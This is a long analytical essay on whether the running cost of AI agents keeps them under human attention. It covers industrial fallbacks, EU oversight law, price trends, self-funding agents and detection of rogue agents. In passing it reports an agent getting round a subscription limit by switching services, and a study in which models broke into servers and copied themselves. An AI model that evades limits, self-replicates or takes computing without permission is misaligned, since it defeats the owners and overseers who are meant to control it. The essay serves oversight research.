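Suppose an AI controller would let a column overfill once in ten years. An operator who responds to a separate alarm fails to prevent the accident one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown system fails one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the accident happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Without the operator, it happens once in 1,000 years. If the company accepts no more than one accident in 10,000 years, it can remove the operator only by adding another safeguard at least as reliable as the operator,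 however much or little the controller costs to run.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards share no weakness. A shutdown system therefore needs its own sensors, logic and valves, so that it still works when the AI or the ordinary control system is wrong. An operator counts as a safeguard only if the alarm works without the AI and leaves enough time to act. CISA adds that AI can raise false alarms, which distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. It also warns of "model drift", in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions depart from its training data, for example after a change to the production process. A hazard analysis that was sound when the controller was new may therefore need revision.

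Licensing rules can require a fixed minimum of human attention. American rules have long required a licensed operator to be at the controls of a nuclear power reactor whenever it is running. Liability has a less direct effect. A company whose plant injures people may face compensation claims, prosecution or the loss of its operating permit, and its insurer may object if the company removes operators without redoing the hazard analysis. These costs depend on the damage the plant could do, so they don't fall when computing gets cheaper.

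### European rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act will add a duty of human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it in a safe state. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Neither article requires someone to watch the system at all hours, because the oversight measures depend on the risk and on how the organisation uses the system.

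These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, so a controller that a plant installs in 2027 could run for years without being subject to the duties.

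The 2026 regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component to a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The law firm Cooley writes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* that AI that only assists users or optimises performance will not automatically be high-risk if its failure poses no danger. A European plant with a controller like the one at Yokkaichi, which is meant to save steam and keep quality steady, would have to show what happens when the controller fails.

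The 2026 regulation exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's high-risk rules, including the direct application of Article 14, and requires the European Commission to add matching requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Under its general requirements, losing power or a network connection must not create a hazardous situation, which matters for any machine that depends on a remote AI model.

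### Installations that run without staff on site

Some industrial sites operate safely with nobody there. In 2018, the Norwegian company Equinor opened Oseberg H, a North Sea oil platform with no living quarters or helicopter deck. Operators control it from another platform, and Equinor planned for maintenance crews to visit only once or twice a year. Many hydroelectric and pumping stations also run without staff on site.

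An unstaffed installation may still have a supervisor in a distant control room who follows the readings and can shut it down. But that person may have several sites to watch. If one post covers ten platforms equally, each gets an average of six minutes of attention an hour, at a cost of about $50,000 a year.

Engineers compensate for this in the design. They keep the equipment simple, choose valves that close when they lose power or their control signal, and have the site shut down automatically if it detects a serious fault. The company accepts the expense partly because housing and transporting people offshore is costly, and partly because people who aren't on the platform can't be hurt there. The platform has to be designed from the start to be safe with nobody present. A company that withdraws the operators from a plant designed for them hasn't done that design work, however reliable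 its AI has been.

### When the controller stops

An agent that runs out of money stops regardless of the state of the plant. An expired payment card or a failure at the provider can have the same effect. A half-finished program can wait until morning, but a distillation column keeps receiving liquid and heat. Operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, so if the controller stopped and left the valves in their last position, the liquid level might start to drift within a similar time. The shutdown system should then stop the column, but the company would lose production, and restarting has its own risks.

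If the safeguards fail as well, an uncorrected liquid level can be deadly. In 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery pumped liquid into a distillation column for more than three hours while none was flowing out. The column overfilled, the escaping fuel exploded and 15 people died. AI played no part in the accident.

To design a safe fallback, engineers first decide what "safe" means for each piece of equipment. A conveyor belt can stop, but a hot reactor may need its cooling pumps to keep running. Engineers also have to plan for the agent stopping partway through a sequence, for example after opening the valve that fills a tank but before opening the one that drains it. For each such point, they need to define the next safe step for the control system or the operator to take.

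Something other than the AI has to detect that the AI has stopped. Engineers often use a watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm or starts a fallback when an expected signal fails to arrive. Yokogawa's small controller includes a watchdog and an output that can report a fault to other equipment. Its software can also switch from AI control to a PID calculation. PID control did not work well enough on the Yokkaichi valves, so a fallback there would also need either an operator within minutes or a less efficient way of running the column that conventional control could hold steady.

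An agent may reach its budget limit without warning. In 26 of the 48 construction runs under the lower token limit, Li and colleagues' agent used up its budget before it had changed anything in the empty model. When they included the number of remaining tokens in every tool result on two construction tasks, the share of runs that hit the limit fell from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16. An agent that controls equipment should have the same information, and its operators need their own warning in case the agent doesn't act on it.

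The budget must also cover the time needed to hand over control or shut down in an orderly way. If a qualified person needs two hours to arrive and a shutdown takes six, the agent, at $15 an hour, needs a reserve of $120. An hour of lost production costs $3,600, so a company has no good financial reason to let a spending limit cut off an agent that is controlling a running plant. When spending reaches the limit, the handover should start while the reserve keeps the agent working. Engineers can test this by switching the AI off on purpose, with operators standing by, and timing how long the operators take to bring the plant under control.

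## Estimating how long the cost will stay high

Premise 4 of the attention argument is that the cost stays high. This depends on whether the payer keeps buying the same ability or moves to the newest models. The price of a fixed ability, such as answering a particular set of science questions, falls quickly once some model has it. Spending on the newest models can rise over the same period, because they may be larger, reason for longer and take on bigger jobs.

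### The price of a fixed ability

Epoch AI defines the "price of thought" as what it costs for an AI model to reach a given score on a standard test, or benchmark. Its researchers tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over the past three years. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

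If costs fall 13-fold a year, the example agent's hourly cost would drop from $15 to about $1.15 after one year and 9 cents after two. Avoiding wasted computing can justify at most nine minutes of a person's time per hour today, but would justify at most about 41 seconds after one year and three seconds after two. Someone who would notice an unexpected bill once it reached $1,000 would do so after 67 hours at $15 an hour, but only after about 36 days at $1.15 and 15 months at 9 cents.

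This projection assumes that the agent does the same amount of work each hour. Epoch AI measured the cost of answering a question, and a cheaper model may also be faster. If the agent did four times as much work per hour after a year, it would cost about $4.60 an hour.

The rate also varies with the kind of task and how long models have been able to do it. Roodman and Bye report that prices fall 7-fold to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If the example agent does work that models first managed two years ago, another year would bring its cost down to about $3.20 an hour, well above $1.15.

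Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and readers of their summary raised two further problems. One pointed out that real work also needs retries, checks and a person's approval, and expected the cost of these to fall much more slowly. If so, the total price of a finished job will fall slowly even as the cost of computing becomes trivial, and anyone trying to save money will look to cut the human part. Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall in prices comes from investors covering AI companies' losses. Prices that depend on this subsidy could rise again if it ended.

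### What customers actually pay

Most customers don't search for the cheapest model that will do the job, so their costs fall more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, dated from February 2024 to August 2026. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a customer who stayed with the same model fell by only about 7 per cent a year, because providers rarely cut a model's price after release.

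Zhu then estimated each model's ability from its benchmark scores and calculated how the price of a given level of ability had changed across the market. That price fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Other ways of handling errors in the ability scores gave central estimates between 29 and 59 per cent. The whole fall came from new models that were more capable than the old ones but had similar prices. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7 per cent a year.

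These results are hard to compare with Epoch AI's. Zhu measured the price of a token, while Epoch AI measured the cost of an answer, which also falls when a model needs fewer tokens. Epoch AI also followed only the cheapest option. But when Zhu similarly tracked the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of ability, that price fell by only 37 or 57 per cent a year, depending on the level. Zhu's data on the cost of whole tasks showed no clear decline. They covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI had identified as the cheapest for their performance, so they don't show whether the 13-fold figure is right.

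Earlier estimates differ just as widely. Studies that Zhu reviews found that the cost of a given level of performance fell between 5-fold and 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

The table applies four of these trends to the example agent, assuming that it uses the same number of tokens an hour in every row that relies on token prices.

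| What the payer buys | Yearly change | Burn rate after one year | Burn rate after two years | Most watching that wasted computing could justify after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model throughout | falls 7% | $14 | $13 | 8 minutes an hour |
| A typical model of the same ability | falls 40% | $9 | $5.40 | 3 minutes an hour |
| The cheapest model with the same benchmark score | falls 13-fold | $1.15 | 9 cents | 3 seconds an hour |
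| A typical model of the day, whatever its ability | rises 7% | $16 | $17 | 10 minutes an hour |

The slower trends may well be better for predicting what a particular company will spend, since many firms leave a working system alone. But a safety assurance has to allow for the fastest trend, because whoever pays for the agent can switch to a cheaper model at any time. The agent could then do the same harm at a thirteenth of the price or less.

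The cheapest option may soon be a machine the payer already owns. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that lag still holds, a model as capable as one that costs $15 an hour today could run next year on hardware no more expensive than the workstation described earlier, for 43 cents an hour or less. But the lag may be longer for agents. Epoch AI compared models mainly on exam-style questions and people's preferences between answers, and a small model that does well on those can still fail at long jobs, as the local agent did when it built only one working power converter in 48 attempts.

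### When ability comes from more computing per use

The argument for expecting high costs to last concerns the newest abilities. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord considers what happens if companies stop getting much benefit from larger training runs and instead improve their models by using more inference, the computation a model does on each task. His rule of thumb is that ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as five times as much training. To match the benefit of a tenfold larger training run without more training, a company would need about 27 times as much inference, which would raise the cost of the example agent to about $400 an hour.

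This is the reasoning behind Ord's suggestion that the first human-level systems might cost more than people for a while, which would leave time to study them and to demonstrate them to governments. (Ord's separate analysis of hourly costs, discussed earlier, looks for signs that this is already happening.)

The time that would give depends almost entirely on how fast the price falls. Suppose the first such system works at human speed and costs $1,500 an hour, compared with $100 for a person. If its price falls 13-fold a year, it would match the human price in about 13 months. At the 75-fold annual rate that Roodman and Bye found for new abilities, that would take less than eight months. At Zhu's rate of 40 per cent a year, it would take more than five years.

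The attention argument would be strongest during this period. A full-time watcher would add only a fifteenth to the cost of the run, and would recover that cost by preventing about 7 per cent of the run from being wasted. But a safety case that relied on this argument would need an expiry date, which nobody could set with much confidence.

A developer can also deliberately shorten the time that costs stay high. Ord describes how a company could use a model that reasons at great length to train a successor that reaches the same answers with less reasoning, then repeat the process with the successor. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. For each move, the program ran its neural network thousands of times to search possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, which made the next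 round of searching stronger. After 40 days of training, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185, far above the best human players. Without search, the network's rating was 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional.

AlphaGo Zero provides evidence both that high costs will fall and that they will persist. Its training produced a network that could play at a professional level without search, so an ability that had once required heavy computing became very cheap. The best play still needed search. If language models behave similarly, the newest abilities will remain expensive while slightly older ones become cheap. Ord is unsure whether this training method would work for language models, because the gains might soon level off, each round of training might take too long, or the successor models might have to be much larger. He adds that if companies use extra inference mainly for training,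 outsiders may know less about the strongest models.

The later version of Ord's essay makes a slightly more cautious claim about open-weight models, which anyone can download. It concludes that heavy inference would "somewhat" lower their importance.

### How many copies the same hardware can run

Karnofsky's older scenario, in which the first developer of human-level AI can run several hundred million copies of it, suggests that operating costs may not stay high for long. The scenario assumes that training a model takes far more computing power than running it.

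According to Ord's essay, the computing used in training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens, and the computing used in operation is proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens processed. The number of weights cancels out when the two are compared. Ord's round figure for a model like GPT-4 is ten trillion training tokens, so the same amount of computing could later produce something like ten trillion tokens of output. A copy that writes ten words a second, or about 13 tokens, produces around 420 million tokens a year. On this simple calculation, the training computing is enough to run about 24,000 copies for a year.

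Two corrections raise the estimated number of copies to about 285,000. Training takes about three times as much computing per token as operation does, and if the training run lasted three months, its chips could do four times as much computing in a full year. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a similar figure of 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each producing ten words a second. Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies would require a training run about a thousand times larger relative to the computing each copy uses.

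Ord objected that if each task takes a hundred times more inference, only a hundredth as many copies can run. That is true if the model writes a hundred answers in parallel and picks the best, because it then occupies a hundred times more hardware. But a model that reasons a hundred times longer at the same speed needs no more hardware at any moment, so the chips can run as many copies as before, and a job that used to take half an hour takes 50 hours. In that case, more computing per task makes unsupervised runs longer without reducing the number of agents that someone would have to watch.

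Reasoning models were expensive at first, when running o3 on a single puzzle could cost $3,000, but their costs have since fallen. In METR's records, a successful task by a later frontier model typically costs about 3 per cent of what a person would charge. The supply of hardware has also grown. Epoch AI estimates that chips made through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents continuously. Li and Bye calculate that these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

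Those chips belong to the whole industry, so the figure does not directly test Karnofsky's claim about a single developer. According to Epoch AI's research list, *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025. If they had the same share of the new chips, they could run between 7 million and 51 million frontier agents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, predicts that a single leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027. Each would think 50 times as fast as a person, and together they would use 6 per cent of the company's computing.

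For current models, Karnofsky's expectation of very large numbers has held up better than the hope that cost would keep them few. But both writers had human-level systems in mind, and today's models still fall short of that by some measures. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models some of its own staff's work in November 2026, and *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The first system to meet that standard could still be expensive for a while. Running many systems may also be less useful than it sounds, because somebody has to divide the work and combine the results. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues that this could limit what millions of automated researchers achieve.

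### Shortages of chips and power

A shortage of computing capacity could keep prices up even when the technology improves. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that global capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity to run agents has recently grown faster, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which accounts for memory and for how quickly chips exchange data. Both affect how many agents a chip can serve. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same year.

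Demand for AI chips still exceeded this supply as of November 2026, according to Epoch AI. It estimated that Anthropic alone had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that the company's yearly spending was growing about fourfold. AI chips also depend on two scarce inputs, a fast type of memory and a packaging process that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of both in 2025.

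Electricity may be another limit. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that investors and developers are discussing whether demand for AI is growing faster than companies can build data centres and supply them with power.

Zhu's index may show the effect of these shortages. The price of a fixed level of ability fell sharply in 2025 but showed no clear change between January and July 2026, when developers' demand for programming agents was straining supply. The evidence is weak, because the uncertainty interval for those seven months runs from a 17 per cent fall to a 32 per cent rise. Zhu also found that prices drop mainly in months when important new models appear, so prices may have stayed flat only because few cheap ones appeared.

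In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the analyst Benedict Evans doesn't expect the shortage to last, because a trillion dollars or more of investment in data centres is planned and efficiency is improving rapidly. He attributes the shortage in the first half of 2026 to sudden demand from a single use, software development. Other uses could grow just as suddenly, so it is hard to predict when the shortage will end. Relying on it to keep an agent expensive is risky, because the industry is spending so much to end it.

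### Whether scarcity shortens runs

A shortage can reduce the number of runs without shortening the ones that remain. Suppose it doubles the example agent's price to $30 an hour. The 60-hour weekend run then costs $1,800 instead of $900, and avoiding wasted computing could justify up to 18 minutes of human attention an hour. A customer who expects a result worth $1,200 cancels the run, but one who expects a result worth $5,000 goes ahead and probably lets the agent finish, since half a run may produce nothing useful.

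AI companies responded to the 2026 shortage in much the same way. Scientific American reports that OpenAI began to close Sora, its video-generation service, while the number of developers using Codex each week rose to four million. Closing Sora freed computing power for agents, which can run for hours. Anthropic stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions. Users who wanted to keep running these tools on Anthropic's models would have had to pay another way.

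Scarcity shortened some runs. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their allowances faster at peak hours, so an agent started on a busy afternoon could reach its limit sooner. It had also lowered a default setting for Claude Code's reasoning. But tighter limits at busy times give subscribers a reason to move long jobs to nights or weekends, when they are less likely to be watching. Some agents may also get around the limit, as one did when its Codex subscription ran out and it sent the work to a pay-by-token service.

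Scarcity also gives chip owners a stronger incentive to keep their hardware busy overnight, because they could sell any hours it would otherwise sit idle. Scarcity does not affect people who run an open-weight model on a workstation they already own.

### Electricity supply as a point of oversight

Some writers hope to use AI's dependence on electricity more directly. A company planning a gigawatt data centre has to arrange its power supply years ahead, so grid operators and officials know about the site before it opens. A government could require the company to report how it uses the computing, or offer to approve a power plant faster in return for some control. Large sites are also hard to hide. Even a research group, Epoch AI, was able to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus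 2 in Tennessee.

Electricity data could help a government estimate how many agents a company or country can run, and could reveal a large undeclared site. They would be much less useful for supervising a particular agent, because a chip can draw the same power whether the agent is breaking into a hospital's computers or writing a report.

Monitoring only large sites would also miss agents that companies spread across smaller ones. Suppose a government monitors every site that draws more than 10 megawatts. On the earlier assumptions, an eight-chip server uses about 18 kilowatts and runs 64 open-weight agents. A site just below the threshold could therefore hold about 550 servers and run about 35,000 of these agents, or between 600 and 3,200 frontier agents. A company could open ten such sites, and none would be monitored. The threshold would also miss more agents as hardware improved. If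 each megawatt could support twice as many agents a year later, the same site could run 70,000 open-weight agents.

Lowering the threshold would catch more sites but also many ordinary electricity users. A single server draws 18 kilowatts, as a small business can, and the 1-kilowatt workstation draws less than many electric heaters.

A site can also produce its own power. A company facing a long wait for a grid connection has a reason to install gas turbines, and a site that runs on them may barely appear in the grid operator's records. The government could still learn of a site that large from its gas supplier or permit applications. But a single server can run on a diesel generator, which needs neither a pipeline nor a grid connection.

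Cutting off the power is also a blunt way to intervene, because it stops every system at the site, including those that customers depend on. Most data centres have batteries and generators designed to keep the computers running through a power cut. Officials would also first need someone monitoring an agent there to tell them that it was doing something dangerous.

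## Asking who pays for the computing

Premise 5 of the attention argument is that the payer would stop a misbehaving system. This can be false even when an hour of computing is expensive and the payer knows what the agent is doing. Some payers accept the risk, and others don't want to interrupt an agent that makes them money. An agent might also earn enough to pay for its own computing, or run on computers whose owner doesn't know it is there.

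### Payers who accept the risk

In *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, Stakenborg estimates that a frontier agent running continuously costs about $152,000 a year. This is the earlier base case of $17.60 an hour, multiplied by twelve months of 720 hours. The estimate assumes that the agent takes an hour to do an hour of human work, so an agent that worked four times as fast would cost about $608,000 a year.

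Few individuals could afford either amount, but both would be negligible for a large company. Amazon reportedly spent $500 million a month on AI, or $152,000 about every 13 minutes. A government agency with a budget of $1 billion a year could run 50 of these agents for $7.6 million, less than 1 per cent of its budget. Stakenborg calls such costs "rounding errors" for a state intelligence service.

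Stakenborg replies that the money doesn't buy much. At a five-hour time horizon, an agent completes a week-long job about 5 per cent of the time, so 50 agents attempting one each would complete two or three. But at the 40-hour horizon that METR's latest results suggest, they would complete 25. Stakenborg expects a state to run short of people who can plan the jobs and combine the results long before it runs short of money.

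The agency's supervisors might follow the agents closely and be able to stop them at any moment. But if the agents were attacking another country's power grid, the supervisors would want them to succeed. This would fit the attention argument's claim that an expensive system gets human attention, but that attention would not protect anyone outside the agency.

A payer can also be careless without being hostile. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest that someone might release a self-funding agent as an open-ended experiment and then lose interest. They compare this with the early history of Bitcoin.

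### Agents that earn more than they cost

When an agent's work sells for more than it costs, the owner loses money by stopping it. Suppose an agent with a 40-hour horizon does a week-long job that a person would charge $6,000 for. It needs two attempts on average, which use $1,408 of computing over 80 hours. If an automated test can tell which attempt succeeded, the owner makes $4,592. Each hour the owner paused the agent to investigate something odd would save $17.60 in computing but give up $75 in sales.

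An owner who sells an agent's work has good reason to watch the sales figures, which will show a fault that spoils the work. But they may show no sign of harm to someone else if the agent still delivers good work.

Success can also make people pay less attention. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, installed an AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's office around mid-2025. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying that after six months the machine was "doing so well that it started to become a bit boring". Petersson gave no financial accounts and has an interest in the machine's reputation. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that another of the company's vending machines went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated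 it into giving away its stock.

### A model of an agent that supports itself

An owner who collects an agent's profits can still switch it off. The owner matters less if the agent holds the money and buys its own computing. Qu and colleagues say that such an agent breaks even when:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

Above this threshold, the agent no longer depends on anyone's budget, but it still depends on a particular computer or on an account linked to somebody's identity. Shutting down the computer or closing the account would stop it however much money it had. To keep running despite this, it would have to start copies on new machines faster than people could shut them down.

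Stakenborg's essay models whether an agent could earn enough to pay for its computing. The agent does week-long jobs for clients, and a second AI model checks the results and holds back the failures it finds. With a 40-hour horizon, the agent succeeds in half its attempts. The checker would catch 90 per cent of failures if its mistakes were unrelated to the agent's, but similar models tend to miss the same things. Stakenborg assumes that this overlap halves the figure to 45 per cent.

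Out of 100 attempts, the pair would therefore deliver 50 good results and 27.5 bad ones. About 65 per cent of the delivered results (50 ÷ 77.5) would be good, a share Stakenborg calls precision. The table shows the same calculation for three arrangements, at $704 of computing per attempt and excluding the checker's cost.

| Arrangement | Failures caught | Attempts delivered | Precision | Computing per delivered job |
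|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0% | 100% | 50% | $704 |
| Checker that shares some of the agent's blind spots | 45% | 77.5% | 65% | $908 |
| Fully independent checker | 90% | 55% | 91% | $1,280 |

Stakenborg's cost for the middle row is $1,003, which leaves about $95 for the checker. On these assumptions, the essay's figures for the independent checker (81 per cent precision and a cost of $448) must be wrong, because a single attempt already costs $704.

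Clients in the model pay $6,000 a job, the same as they would pay a person. The pair makes an average profit of $3,923 on each delivery, which implies that clients refuse to pay for about half of the bad work. With about nine regular clients, the pair makes $237,000 a month, or $2.8 million a year. To earn that, it has to attempt 78 jobs a month and deliver about 60, and the attempts would take a person some 3,100 hours. A month has only 720 hours, so the agent would have to work more than four times as fast as a person or run as several copies.

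Higher computing prices would not stop this business. At 50 cents a step instead of 22, a delivered job would cost about $2,300, still less than half of what the pair collects for it on average. The assumption about demand is much more doubtful. The business would need nine clients who each order six or seven week-long jobs a month, at the full human price, from a seller whose work is bad a third of the time. Any firm could also buy the same computing and charge less. If competition pushed the price down to about $1,200, the pair would only break even.

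It also has to find its first clients. Stakenborg treats setting up the business as a single plan that would take a person 160 hours, and puts the chance of success at a 40-hour horizon at 16.1 per cent in some places and 12.5 per cent in others. The essay's formula supports the higher figure. The plan is four times as long as the horizon, so the chance of success is 0.5 raised to the power of 4^0.7 (2.64), or about 0.16.

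At those odds, the pair needs about six attempts on average, which would use $17,500 of computing before it earned anything. Ten attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, but they may not be, since METR has found that an agent can fail the same task every time. Someone has to provide the $17,500, so even a self-supporting agent needs a sponsor at first, unless it takes the computing without permission.

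METR's latest results suggest that agents have already reached these odds, if starting a business resembles METR's tasks, most of which have a clear test of success.

### Trials with real money

So far, agents in the real economy have earned far less than the model predicts. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) set up six agents, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to support themselves in the outside world. They started with a fixed balance of $600 and were supposed to die if the money ran out. None earned enough to continue. The researchers then replaced the fixed balance with an allowance of $15 a day.

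The first income came after about 12 weeks, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had written and published. That would cover eight hours of a $15 daily allowance. Masumori and colleagues blame the agents' weakness at finding useful work for themselves and an internet built for people, where phone checks and tests that users are human keep agents out. Running costs also mattered, since the software at first woke one agent every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget waking up overnight and going back to sleep.

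Andon Labs has tried larger businesses. In mid-April 2026 it put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a Stockholm café with a budget of $21,000. By 12 May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of the budget, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of that went on setup, but Mona had also ordered canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves.

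The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Ten sales at an assumed $8 each bring in $80, which would run the example agent for about five hours, leaving nothing for wages or coffee.

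In San Francisco, the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year shop lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September, a Slashdot headline about an SFGate reporter's visit described the shop as having no customers and "losing money fast".

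An online business with no rent or staff may break even more easily. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $1.19 an hour. They don't give its costs. At the example agent's $15 an hour, it would have lost more than $2,300 that week. It would have made a profit of about $32 using a model they mention that costs about $1 an hour to run. Lower costs could therefore make a very poor business self-supporting. However, they found little evidence that agents can support themselves for long, and no thorough test that measures both what agents earn and what they spend.

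None of these failures shows that an unprofitable agent will soon stop running. Masumori and colleagues' agents kept running because the researchers paid the allowance, and the café was still open after seven months of losses. In both cases, the people paying wanted to see what would happen.

These funders also kept some control. Masumori and colleagues removed a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation, but they metered the agents' spending, monitored their behaviour and could halt any of them. Andon Labs itself employs the San Francisco shop's human staff and guarantees their pay. Others could run similar experiments without such safeguards.

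### Computing taken without permission

An agent that uses somebody else's computers without paying doesn't need to earn anything. The owner would usually want to stop it, but would have to discover it first.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by Palisade Research, a group that investigates dangerous AI abilities, tested whether models could spread in this way. The researchers told each model to break into a test server and install a working copy of an AI model there. No person helped during the run. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rates to 27 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B and 73 per cent for Opus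 4.6.

The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model, while Qwen3.6-27B copied itself. In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy starting the next, before the researchers ended the experiment.

A copy of this kind is cheap enough to escape notice. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Even at $2, unauthorised use would add only about $1,000 to a bill in three weeks. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In ten days, the copy would use at most $480 of chip time. If the victim owns the chip, the only extra expense may be electricity, at a few dollars a week or less, depending on how busy the chip already was.

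The test was much easier than a real attack. The researchers built each server with one simple weakness and no other defences, and told the model which server to attack. Few servers on the internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones would probably be the main obstacle. The test measured only whether models could replicate when told to, not whether they would try unprompted. The researchers note that the UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

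Running costs give more protection against the most capable models. A frontier model acting on its own would first need to obtain its weights, and Air and colleagues caution that running it may take specialised infrastructure and far more hardware. A frontier agent uses 11 to 58 times as much hardware as an efficient open-weight one, according to Epoch AI's figures. An intruder would find it harder to take over that much hardware unnoticed than a single idle chip. But Air and colleagues expect this barrier to weaken as small models improve, and an agent could also use a smaller model than its own.

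### Traces in spending and infrastructure

Defenders of the attention argument can reply that a large model leaves traces wherever it runs, in cloud bills, purchases of chip time and network traffic, and that someone else might see these even if the payer won't act. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examined whether outsiders could use public information to detect AI systems operating beyond human control. It drew on a review of existing research and interviews with 14 experts in fields such as AI security and digital investigation.

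The study's most promising idea is the "inference chokepoint". A few cloud providers run most of the world's frontier models, so an agent that depends on one of these models has to keep contacting a provider. The study's summary describes this as the most reliable structural point of detection now available. The detailed findings are more cautious, rating the feasibility of monitoring this traffic as medium. The interviews also suggested that a rogue agent's use of computing would be hard to distinguish from legitimate automated traffic.

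Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could write 5 million tokens a day at a cost of about $75, not counting the tokens it reads. If the agent reads 153 tokens for each one it writes, the total is about $630 a day at the input prices assumed earlier. The agent would therefore leave a larger spending trace than their figure suggests, but many ordinary business customers spend as much.

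The best evidence in the study comes from monitoring conversations rather than spending. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, such as deceiving users or getting around safeguards. This shows that outsiders can find worrying behaviour by reading what AI systems write, but not that they could find it from spending.

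Bollinger and colleagues offer only hypotheses about spending and infrastructure. They propose that investigators combine spending data with an agent's outputs and the setting it works in, but they call their methods exploratory. They could not validate these methods on a real case of loss of control because nobody has confirmed one.

Another obstacle is that cloud providers hold most of the useful records, and they are generally not the organisations looking for AI safety problems. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of detecting an agent's spread across new infrastructure as low with public information, but high if regulators could see the providers' records. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's machine leaves much less evidence for outsiders to find.

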